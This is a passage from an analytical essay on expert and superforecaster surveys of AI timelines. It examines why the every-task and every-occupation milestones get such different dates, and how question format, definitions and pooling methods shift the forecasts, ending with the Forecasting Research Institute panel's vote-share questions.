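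According to Portfolio, the survey team is still unsure why the gap is so large. In their preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may expect a disruption to science, that thinking through particular jobs may change their expectations, or that they may read the questions differently from how the team meant them. The gap may also come from how people judge probabilities and from the arithmetic that turns their answers into dates.

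### The assumption that science continues

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. If this difference explains the gap, respondents must have thought a disruption very likely.

Adamczewski lists the average answers in the fixed-years format before any curve-fitting, and these show how likely a disruption would have to be to reconcile the HLMI and FAOL answers. If HLMI entails FAOL and both groups held the same views, the FAOL answer must be at least the HLMI answer multiplied by the chance of no disruption. Dividing the FAOL answer by the HLMI answer therefore gives the highest chance of no disruption that could reconcile the two. The last column subtracts this from 100% to give the lowest chance of disruption that could do so.

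| Years ahead | Average chance of HLMI | Average chance of FAOL | Chance of disruption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.0% | At least 67% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 12.3% | At least 65% |
| 40 (HLMI), 50 (FAOL) | 54.6% | 24.7% | At least 55% |

For this explanation to fit the first row, researchers in October 2023 would have had to believe there was a two-in-three chance that some catastrophe would derail AI research by 2033. Elsewhere in the survey, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The team didn't ask about wars or pandemics, but those would have to make up nearly all the rest of the two-in-three chance. The FAOL group would also have had to react to the absence of a sentence they had never seen. The explanation may account for a few years of the gap, but hardly for most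 of it.

### The questions that came first

The FAOL group dated particular jobs first, and a result from psychology suggests that this could have made them more pessimistic.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which together cover the same deaths, added up to 73%. Listing the parts of a possibility brings to mind cases that the general description leaves out, so the possibility seems more likely. This is called the unpacking effect. In the theory, each description has a level of support *s*, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is

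P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking B raises *s(B)* and so lowers the probability of A.

FAOL arrives only when every occupation is automatable, so it won't arrive by 2043 if even one occupation, such as surgeon or AI researcher, can't be automated by then. The survey's earlier questions name such occupations and therefore unpack "not by 2043". If "by 2043" and "not by 2043" start with equal support, the chance of FAOL by 2043 is 50%. If thinking about surgeons and researchers doubles the support for "not by 2043", the chance falls to a third. Support theory thus predicts later dates for FAOL, which is the direction the survey found.

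The size of the gap is also plausible. In the raw answers, the average chance of *not* reaching the milestone within 20 years is 65% for HLMI and 88% for FAOL, which is 1.34 times as high. The students' estimates for the separate natural causes added up to 73%, which is 1.26 times their estimate for natural causes as a whole. This comparison favors the theory, because the students judged each cause separately, and reminding people of the parts usually has a smaller effect.

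But the theory doesn't explain why some individual occupations also have later dates than HLMI. In the 2023 results, surgeon and AI researcher both do, and respondents dated them before they had to think of the last job to be automated. Unpacking may still push FAOL further into the future than these two occupations.

The conjunction fallacy, which is judging a more demanding claim to be more probable than a less demanding one, looks like a better match at first. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested it on 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone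 and 0.47% for both events, although both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

As in the AI survey, separate groups judged the two claims, and the more demanding one seemed more likely. The survey answers therefore have the form of a conjunction fallacy, but the usual explanation doesn't fit them. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. The HLMI question adds no such detail to the FAOL question. The HLMI question is one abstract sentence, while the FAOL block is full of concrete jobs. If vivid detail made a milestone seem more probable here, FAOL would have received earlier dates than HLMI, the opposite of what the survey found.

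### What respondents take an occupation to be

Perhaps respondents made no error of probability at all and simply thought of two different events. They could have done so in several ways.

One possible explanation is that respondents were thinking of adoption. They were told to consider feasibility, but "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, and Sarma and colleagues, who study such forecasts professionally, read it that way. If respondents did the same, the gap would measure how long they expect adoption to take. That expected delay should be fairly stable, since a year or two of research news reveals little about how fast hospitals and law courts change. Yet the gap fell from 104 years in summer 2022 to 56 in December 2024. If respondents had adoption in mind, they should also have given later dates for truck drivers and retail salespeople, but the pooled 2023 dates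 for both came before the date for HLMI.

The changes from 2022 to 2023 support the same conclusion. In the trimmed averages reported by Grace and colleagues, the expected wait until machines could do the job fell by about 22 years for AI researchers, 6 for surgeons and 3 for retail salespeople, and barely changed for truck drivers. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Respondents seem to have revised their view of what machines could do, especially for a job that consists of reading, writing and programming.

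Trust and law could also push forecasts for occupations later. Respondents were told to ignore advantages that come from being human, but they might still have counted a surgeon's license or a patient's reluctance. However, they gave a later date for AI research than for surgery, even though AI research requires no license.

Grace and colleagues also suggest, from their experience of testing the questions, that people may include physical work when they think about occupations but leave it out when they think about tasks. This fits the answers for surgeons but not those for AI researchers, who do little physical work. It also doesn't explain why respondents expected machines to wire houses years before HLMI, or why the jobs they named as likely to be automated last were most often in computing and mathematics.

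A fourth reading fits these results better. Respondents may take a "task" to be a bounded assignment that somebody else has specified, while an occupation includes deciding what needs doing, noticing that a project has gone wrong, and answering for the result over years. Several of the survey's task descriptions are such assignments. The machine-learning paper task, for example, starts from a research question that somebody else supplies, whereas an AI researcher also has to find the question. On this reading, "every task" means every assignment one could give a machine, so HLMI no longer entails FAOL, and a respondent could consistently give AI researcher a later date than HLMI.

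I give this explanation more weight than the others because it accounts for the occupation that the others can't explain. But it is also the easiest to invent after seeing the data, and the survey had no question about what respondents took a task to be.

### What the curves contribute

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting and averaging did not create it. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave a median 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years but a median 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years.

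The curve fitting does affect the size of the gap. For HLMI, the median respondent in this format reached 50% within the period the survey asked about. For FAOL, the survey team had to extend the curve beyond that period. A respondent who gave the median answer each time would have said 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve through the last two answers reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. Two other standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, reach it after 142 and 229 years. All three curves fit the respondent's answers, but their dates for 50% differ by up to 87 years.

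Adamczewski checked how much such choices affect the pooled dates. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through three points, and he judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In the fixed-probabilities examples he examined, the curve fit the 10% or the 90% answer poorly, but never the 50% one. The pooled results hardly changed when he tried a different measure of fit, other standard curves, and flexible curves that pass exactly through all three points.

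The pooling method mattered more. Adamczewski prefers the median probability to the average, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, weighting them equally.

| | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
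| Both merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His FAOL median of 2110 is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues report.)

The merged forecast reaches 80% before either the task or the occupation forecast, which looks impossible for a mixture of the two. It happens because the merged forecast uses the median of respondents' probabilities, while the other two use the mean. If a fifth of respondents give probabilities near zero, they can keep the mean below 80% for centuries, but not the median. The choice between mean and median affects the 50% dates much less. When Adamczewski applied his own method to the two questions separately, he got median years very similar to the original ones, so the gap between tasks and occupations doesn't depend on the pooling method.

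Whether to merge the answers for tasks and occupations at all is more contentious. Adamczewski regards them as answers to one question worded two ways, and notes that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats without complaint. But those two formats ask about the same milestone. If respondents pictured assignments when asked about tasks and whole careers when asked about occupations, the merged date of 2073 is not a forecast for either.

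The shape of the curves also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Around 2050, the original pooled curves for HLMI and FAOL are about 30 percentage points apart. Both curves rise so slowly from there that a moderate difference in probability corresponds to a gap of most of a century between forecast dates.

### How much format alone can do

Question format changes the forecast dates even when the milestone stays the same, but by less than switching from tasks to occupations does. In 2023, asking for the probability of HLMI by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, doubled the forecast wait from 17 years to 34. Asking about occupations instead of tasks nearly quadrupled the forecast wait, from 24 years to 93.

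The format of the question has a large effect on the answers, even for a familiar job. When the team asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. When it asked other respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, most named a year before 2043, which was at the 85th percentile of their answers.

One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 50% chance implies that such a year exists. The answers on FAOL are consistent with this. In the fixed-years format, at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, no more than about 1% can have answered "never" for a 90% chance, because "never" was counted as 100 million years and the average wait was about 1.01 million. The rest named a year, though often a remote one, with the 85th percentile answer at 500 years.

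Changing the question format can double the number of years AI researchers forecast until the same event. Format doesn't cause the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but its effect makes an unexplained factor of four less surprising.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would vary the differences between the two questions separately. It would randomly assign respondents to 16 groups, one for each combination of four factors: wording (task or occupation), assumption about science (present or absent), earlier questions (several examples and "the last to go", or none) and clarification (present or absent). Respondents given the clarification would read that holding down a job counts as a task and that a laboratory demonstration is enough. With the 2,488 people who dated one of the two milestones in 2023, each group would have had about 155 members, and the test of each factor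 could have used all the respondents, with half in each condition.

| Suspected cause | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Assumption about science | FAOL moves earlier when the assumption is present |
| Earlier questions | HLMI moves later when people first date hard tasks |
| "Task" means a bounded assignment | HLMI moves later with the clarification |
| "Occupation" includes adoption | FAOL moves earlier with the clarification |
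| Extrapolation | The gap in years changes when the fixed years extend to 100 and 200 |

The two readings predict movements in different dates, so the experiment should report each date and not only the gap. Showing everyone the other question at the end would also help, because people who then gave FAOL the later date could say whether they had noticed a conflict and whether they thought there was one.

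A smaller test could use the anonymized data that Grace and colleagues have already published. Each person who estimated dates for individual tasks saw only four of the 39. If people who were given hard tasks before the HLMI question also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples shaped what they thought of when they read "every task."

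## The same forecasters asked about several milestones

No respondent in the AI Impacts surveys gave dates for both the every-task and every-occupation milestones, but other researchers have asked the same people about several milestones. Differences between samples cannot explain decades-long gaps between those answers, and if the answers conflict, at least one respondent was inconsistent.

### Four descriptions of advanced AI

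The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear risk and biological risk. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. A follow-up survey took place in the months after the tournament.

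Across the two, participants considered four descriptions of advanced AI. The first was a single, publicly known system that meets the four test criteria already described (conversation, general knowledge, programming and an Atari game). Another was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the book *Superintelligence*, affirming that AGI exists. The follow-up survey added the two definitions compared earlier, AGI as a substitute for human labor and transformative AI (TAI) as growth above 15% in a year. Hadshar gives these median answers:

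| Milestone | Asked in | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests, 50% date | Tournament | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, by 2050 | Tournament | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI, by 2100 | Tournament | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| AGI as a substitute for labor, by 2070 | Follow-up | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| TAI as growth above 15%, by 2070 | Follow-up | 3.75% | 16% | 15% |
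| Growth above 15%, by 2100 | Follow-up | 3% | 10% | 5% |

A journalist could accurately report either that superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060 or that they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. A straight line between their two answers about Bostrom crosses 50% in about 2077. They put the chance of growth above 15% below 50% for the whole century.

Experts expected a system to pass the four tests 14 years sooner than superforecasters did, and they gave AGI by 2070 a probability 12 percentage points higher. The wording of the milestone made a larger difference than the choice of group. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060 but a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which is 37 points lower despite the ten extra years.

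These differing forecasts are compatible. A system might pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs, and Bostrom might apply a looser standard than the follow-up survey did. Systems could also pass the tests late for reasons that have little to do with ability. One team argued that probably no laboratory would aim for exactly these four skills, so the milestone might not be reached until a much more capable system happened to have them all. Another pointed out that if researchers chose a game other than *Montezuma's Revenge*, the required test might never be run. The question also did not exclude catastrophes, and one forecaster answered "never" partly because they put the chance of human extinction above 5%.

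The two groups also seem to disagree about what AGI would do to the economy. A person with the superforecasters' median views would see a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of growth above 15%, so such growth could occur in at most 29% of the futures in which AGI arrives by then. For a person with the experts' median views, the limit is 64%. A superforecaster and an expert who agreed on when AI could replace human labor might therefore still give very different dates for transformative AI.

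### A lower chance by a later year

The last two rows of the table describe the same event with different deadlines. The probability by 2100 must therefore be at least as high as the probability by 2070, yet the experts gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The AI experts among them gave 15% and 5%, and the superforecasters gave 3.75% and 3%.

This violates the ordering rule more clearly than the gap between tasks and occupations does, because the organisers defined both questions by the same figure for world output and asked them in the same survey. Each question was answered by 58 experts.

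If the same 58 people answered both questions, at least one must have contradicted themselves by giving the later deadline a lower chance. The medians alone don't show whether more than one did, because a single person near the middle of the group could reverse the order of the two medians.

The most likely cause is the name. One question used the term "transformative AI", defined as growth above 15%, while the other mentioned only growth. A participant who skimmed the definition would have estimated the chance of AI transforming the world, which is easier to imagine by 2070 than a world economy growing by more than 15% in a year. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, since the event is identical and only the label and the deadline changed. It also undermines the calculation about AGI and growth. If we use the experts' answer for 2100 instead of 2070, the limit falls from 64% to 40%,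 even though growth has thirty more years to occur.

A second inconsistency concerns AGI. The follow-up survey asked participants how strongly they agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", which, counting from 2022, means by the end of 2072. According to Hadshar, about 61% of experts agreed or strongly agreed, but only about 36% gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070. Among superforecasters, the shares were 38% and 26%.

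These shares are more informative about individuals than the medians are. If the same people answered both questions, at least 25% of the experts and 12% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise but gave it less than a 50% chance. The two extra years can hardly explain so many such answers. The statement doesn't define AGI, so some people may have used an easier definition of their own. Others may have ticked "agree" to mean that AGI within 50 years was a serious possibility.

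### Weaknesses of the comparison

The organisers did not pay for accuracy in the follow-up survey, and participants answered it without their teams. These changes seem to have mattered little for the superforecasters, at least on growth. Their median forecast of the chance of growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the follow-up.

The follow-up survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so some participants answered before this striking advance in AI and others after seeing it. Seeing it should have raised their probabilities, but the follow-up probabilities were lower than the tournament's. If ChatGPT had any effect, it probably made the difference between the wordings look smaller than it was.

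A more serious problem is that the forecasters were only roughly the same. Participants could choose their tournament questions, and between 27 and 34 superforecasters answered the ones about the four tests and Bostrom, while 78 answered the follow-up survey. More than half of the superforecasters behind the 13% figure for AGI had therefore given no forecast on those tournament questions. Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians using only people who also answered the follow-up survey, and they hardly changed. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 went from 20.5% to 21%. This check doesn't account for the people who answered only the follow-up survey.

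The figures for AI experts are the least reliable. Only five of them answered the Bostrom question. Five also estimated the chance of growth above 15% by 2100 during the tournament, with a median of 25%. When 23 answered the same question afterwards, the median was 5%. The drop could be due entirely to a change in who answered.

Discussion affected the groups differently too. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question narrowed by 42%, while the spread among AI experts roughly tripled. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument about long-run threats did little to change either side's views.

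None of these weaknesses touches the contradiction about growth, because both of its answers come from the follow-up survey.

It is too early to tell which group had the better dates. The first deadline on the Bostrom question is 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI has advanced faster on benchmarks than participants expected, but adds that short-run accuracy is limited evidence about long-run judgment.

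The gap between wordings is even larger when a model calculates part of the forecast. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, based on putting superforecasters' estimates into a model from the research group Epoch. That model defines the milestone by human-level performance rather than growth.

### From half of paid tasks to nearly all of them

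A 2018 survey comes closer to changing one part of a definition at a time. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI could do a given percentage of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical human, and avoided the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI". They explained that jobs consist of tasks, so AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

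Each respondent considered five milestones. Three were about AI systems collectively doing 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks. The other two required a single, broadly capable system to do 90% or 99%. For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. These are the medians:

| Share of tasks | Done by | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | 50% date | People who implied "never" |
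|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 | 5 |
| 90% | Systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 | 6 |
| 90% | One system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 2050–51 | 8 |
| 99% | Systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 | 15 |
| 99% | One system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 50% of tasks to 90% added 15 years to the median date, and raising it from 90% to 99% added another 25. That is about four and a half months per percentage point for the first increase and almost three years per point for the second. These real forecasters showed the same pattern as the invented one at the start, whose dates for remote work moved slowly until the last few percent.

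Requiring one system to do everything mattered less. It delayed the forecast date for the 90% milestone by seven and a half years. It didn't delay the date for the 99% milestone, except when Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined fitted curves, which gave a delay of about six years. Perhaps respondents thought that AI good enough for 99% of tasks would have to be general anyway.

In this survey, too, changing the threshold shifted the forecast dates more than changing the respondents did. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI expected most of the milestones in roughly half the time that attendees of the two mainstream conferences did, after adjustment for role, region and gender. The forecast wait for the 99%-of-tasks threshold was five times as long as the wait for the 50% threshold.

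The team also asked what share of tasks AI could do at the time of the survey and would be able to do in five and ten years. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. If the share rises evenly between those points, it passes 50% after seven and a half years, but the same people's median forecast for the 50% milestone was ten years. That difference of two and a half years is small compared with the effect of changing the threshold.

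A single system that does 90% of tasks is also a case of AI systems doing 90% of tasks, so the single-system milestone cannot come first. The medians are consistent with this, but the mean time until a 50% chance was 61 years for one system and 65 for systems together. The handling of "never" answers could explain the discrepancy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never" and left it out, which removed eight people from the single-system question and six from the other. Someone who answered 4,000 years for systems together and 6,000 for one system would add about 25 years to the mean for systems together but be left out of the mean for one system, so even consistent answers could help put the means in the wrong order.

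### The same people three years apart

*Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, used two definitions of HLMI, but nobody answered both. The survey team contacted all 2,652 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2018 and gave them the looser definition, which required more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, meaning those in O\*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. The team also recontacted the 352 people who had taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and gave them the original wording, which required every task, so that their answers would be comparable over time.

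The newcomers' 50% date was 2060. The full 2016 sample's date was 2058 when the team recalculated it with the same pooling method, and *Forecasting AI Progress* treats the two dates as a sign of stable opinion. But the definition had since become easier to meet, so the date should have moved earlier if researchers' expectations had stayed the same. The nearly constant date could therefore mean that researchers had come to expect slower progress.

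Answers from people who responded twice give some support to that suspicion. The team could match 49 of the 352 to their earlier answers, and each saw the same wording and question format both times. Their pooled date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. This 14-year shift was not statistically significant in either of the team's main tests (p-values of about 0.10 and 0.11), and it did not appear in both question formats.

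| Group | Measure | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 people, fixed probabilities | Median wait for a 50% chance | 47 years | 40 years |
| 22 people, fixed years | Median chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
| All 49 | Pooled 50% date | 2062 | 2076 |

The median date from the 27 people who gave years for fixed probabilities moved only slightly, from about 2063 to about 2059. The 22 who gave probabilities for fixed years became much more doubtful, and a separate test of their answers gives a p-value of 0.03. The headline shift of 14 years therefore comes from those 22 people. If the team had asked everyone for years, it might have reported no shift or a slightly earlier date.

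In autumn 2019, newcomers gave 2060 for AI performing more than 90% of tasks, and the returning group gave 2076 for AI performing every task. The stricter milestone has the later date, as the definitions require. It is unclear how much of the 16-year difference comes from the definitions, because the returning group was small, had chosen to answer a second time, and had already given somewhat later dates than the full sample in 2016.

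Question format also had a large effect on the newcomers. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes their timelines as 57% shorter under fixed probabilities than under fixed years. That appears to be a misreading of the regression coefficient, which is −0.570 on the logarithm of the wait. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, the wait was 57% as long, or 43% shorter. This is close to the halving that Grace and colleagues found in 2023. The paper also cautions that none of its significant predictors would remain significant after a correction for the number of variables tested.

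This effect helps explain why the 2018 and 2019 surveys produced different dates for the same milestone, 90% of paid tasks at the level of a typical worker. The 2018 date was 2043, a wait of 25 years, and the 2019 date was 2060, a wait of 41 years. The 2018 survey used only fixed probabilities, while the 2019 survey used both formats. If the 41-year wait is midway between the waits the two formats would give, and those waits differ by the estimated ratio, fixed probabilities alone would have given about 31 years in 2019. On that rough calculation, the format accounts for about 10 of the 16 years between the two waits. Much of the rest could be due to the 2018 sample, more than a quarter of which came from the conference on human-level AI.

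Forecasts from two surveys can still be compared after a definition changes if the new definition makes the milestone harder to reach. For nearer milestones, respondents in 2016 estimated when a leading laboratory could achieve each one, while respondents in 2019 estimated when somebody would have achieved it and made it public. An achievement cannot come before it is feasible, so the new definition cannot explain an earlier date in 2019. Thirteen of 18 milestones got earlier dates. For a novel written by AI that reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list, the date moved from 2059 to 2034. A later date would have been ambiguous. Among returning respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, waits for these milestones grew longer, which could mean either that they had become more pessimistic or that they expected laboratories to take time to turn ability into a public result.

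### Whether one view lies behind the dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 forecasts also vary widely by milestone within each group. The median expert gave 2030 for eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for panel agreement on AGI (if it comes before 2100), and the median superforecaster gave 2028 and 2047. Each group's dates for the two milestones are about twenty years apart, while the groups differ by two or three years on each milestone.

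The same group of forecasters can still give incoherent answers, though coherence may be more likely when people can see how the questions relate. Respondents in 2018 saw the percentages in ascending order on successive pages, and someone who had just written 25 years for 90% of tasks was unlikely to write 20 for 99%. In the tournament's follow-up survey, one of the two growth questions was labelled "transformative AI", and the medians came out in the wrong order. The surveys differ in too many other ways to prove that visibility made the difference. If AI Impacts asked about every task and every occupation on one page, the gap would probably shrink, partly because people would adjust their second answer to fit their first.

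Coherent answers may therefore reveal less than they seem to about what a person believes. Someone with a settled expectation about the pace of AI should give early dates for many milestones or late dates for many. *Forecasting AI Progress* tested this with newcomers, who dated both HLMI and a few nearer milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. It found no significant relationship between a person's date for HLMI and their dates for the nearer milestones (p = 0.70 and 0.79 in two versions of the analysis). Noisy answers could hide a weak connection, but a researcher's date for laundry-folding robots would have been little help in predicting their date for HLMI.

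## Forecasts of what a panel will declare

One of the tournament's questions left the philosopher Nick Bostrom to decide whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has since recruited a standing panel and sometimes asks its members to forecast what the panel will say. The answer to such a panel-verdict question is a date or probability for the verdict, which may come before or after the technology arrives.

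### Why the institute lets a panel decide

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three surveys. The institute launched the panel in June 2025 and sends a new survey roughly every month. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 specialised in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute gives prizes for accuracy.

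To award those prizes, the institute needs to know which forecasts were right. Outside data can settle some questions, such as what score AI will reach on a mathematics benchmark, but not others. In the second survey, for example, the institute asked what percentage of expert panelists will agree, by the end of 2030, that each item on a list is a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether these limitations are serious, but the institute can score every forecast by counting its panelists' answers.

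The panel's verdict depends on who belongs to it when it votes. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting the answers to correct for such differences hardly changed the forecasts. Membership also changes, and almost a quarter fewer experts completed the second survey than the first. The institute has planned surveys through 2028, so anyone forecasting a vote in 2050 is forecasting the decision of a panel that would probably include few of today's members.

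### When a majority will say that AGI exists

In the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The question uses the institute's definition of AGI from the earlier comparison: a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

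The experts' conditional median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047. Both groups gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100.

Because a simple majority is enough, the date depends on when panelists of middling skepticism are convinced. A quarter of the panel could deny forever that AGI exists without delaying the verdict.

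No panelist could check alone whether a system meets the definition, since that would mean comparing it with strong professionals in hundreds of occupations. Panelists would presumably rely on what they know of their own fields, published tests and what colleagues say. If a forecaster expects the panel to reach its verdict three years after a qualifying system goes on sale, her date of 2050 for the verdict implies 2047 for AGI itself. If she expects an impressive system to convince the panel before it meets the definition, her date for AGI would be later than her date for the verdict.

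### The date without the condition

For one person who held all the experts' median views, the unconditional chance of a majority by 2050 would be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It would be 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so her unconditional median would fall between 2050 and 2065. If *G(t)* is her conditional curve, the median is the year in which

0.8 · G(t) = 0.5, so G(t) = 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

Her conditional curve rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 62.5%, the halfway mark, in 2057 or 2058.

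This date is sensitive to the probability that a majority ever agrees. With the same conditional curve, the median would be about 2053 if that probability were 90% and about 2063 if it were 70%.

The calculation is only illustrative. The curve probably flattens between 2050 and 2065, so it would reach 62.5% somewhat earlier than a straight line would. A larger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers, and perhaps no expert gave both.

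Suppose three experts give chances of 40%, 80% and 95% and, in some order, conditional years of 2035, 2050 and 2070. The group's medians are 80% and 2050 regardless of who gave which year, but the median unconditional date depends on the pairing. If the 40% expert gave 2070, the 80% expert 2050 and the 95% expert 2035, that date is about 2057. If they instead gave 2035, 2070 and 2050 respectively, it is later than 2070. Knowing which case is closer to the truth would require the individual answers.

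### Two descriptions of the same milestone

A footnote in the institute's announcement defines the AGI milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial AI system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, but this definition is otherwise looser because it has no cost limit, requires no vote, and doesn't require the system to succeed in every occupation.

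A system could meet either description without meeting the other, so the two milestones could arrive in either order. One system could beat the best humans at 95% of all non-physical tasks and still be poor at most of what judges do, which would satisfy the footnote but not the main definition. Another might outperform strong professionals in every occupation without matching the best humans, which would satisfy only the main definition.

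The announcement paraphrases the question, so it doesn't establish which description the panelists saw. They more likely saw the one in the main text, because it has the numerical limits and voting rule needed to score the question. Quoting the 2050 date with the footnote's description may therefore attach the date to a milestone the panel never forecast.

### How a share of votes became a chance

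The AGI question is about how likely a majority is. In its first survey, in 2025, the institute instead gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at that time that each scenario best matched the general level of progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

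When Murphy and colleagues published the results in November 2025, they reported a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. She compared this to an election forecast, in which predicting that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

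The blogger titotal, who took up her criticism, separates three quantities:

- the chance that progress will be rapid;
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice;
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid".

Murphy and colleagues asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". But a footnote described the answers as the chance that panelists would choose "rapid", and the main text reported them as the chance of rapid progress.

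In an example from titotal, a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her forecast that the panel will choose "rapid" should therefore be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, even though she gives only a 23% chance to rapid progress itself.

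The share of votes can differ from both. According to titotal, the institute scored answers by squared error, which means that a panelist does best by giving the average share she expects. If *p* is her chance of rapid progress, *a* the share she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share she expects to choose it otherwise, her best answer is

p · a + (1 − p) · b

This is also the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". It equals *p* when everyone is sure to judge correctly. Bouchard asks what percentage of volcanologists someone should predict will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted, if they see a 51% chance that it will erupt by then. The true figure will be close to either 0% or 100%. The best answer is 51% under squared error, but 100% under absolute error, which penalises a miss in proportion to its size.

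Whether AI progress was rapid is far easier to dispute than whether a volcano erupted, so the panel's votes would probably split. The table shows how much a split could matter.

| What the forecaster expects of the panel | Her best answer if she sees a 23% chance of rapid progress | Chance of rapid progress that makes 23% her best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges correctly | 23% | 23% |
| 85% choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, 15% if not | 31% | 11% |
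| 60% choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, 5% if not | 18% | 33% |

An answer of 23% could thus come from someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at one in nine or from someone who puts it at one in three.

Few panelists probably did this arithmetic during the survey. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the institute was asking. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, later said he had mistaken it for a question about which scenario would get the most votes. Others may have ignored the panel and given their own estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The average of 23% probably combines answers to different questions.

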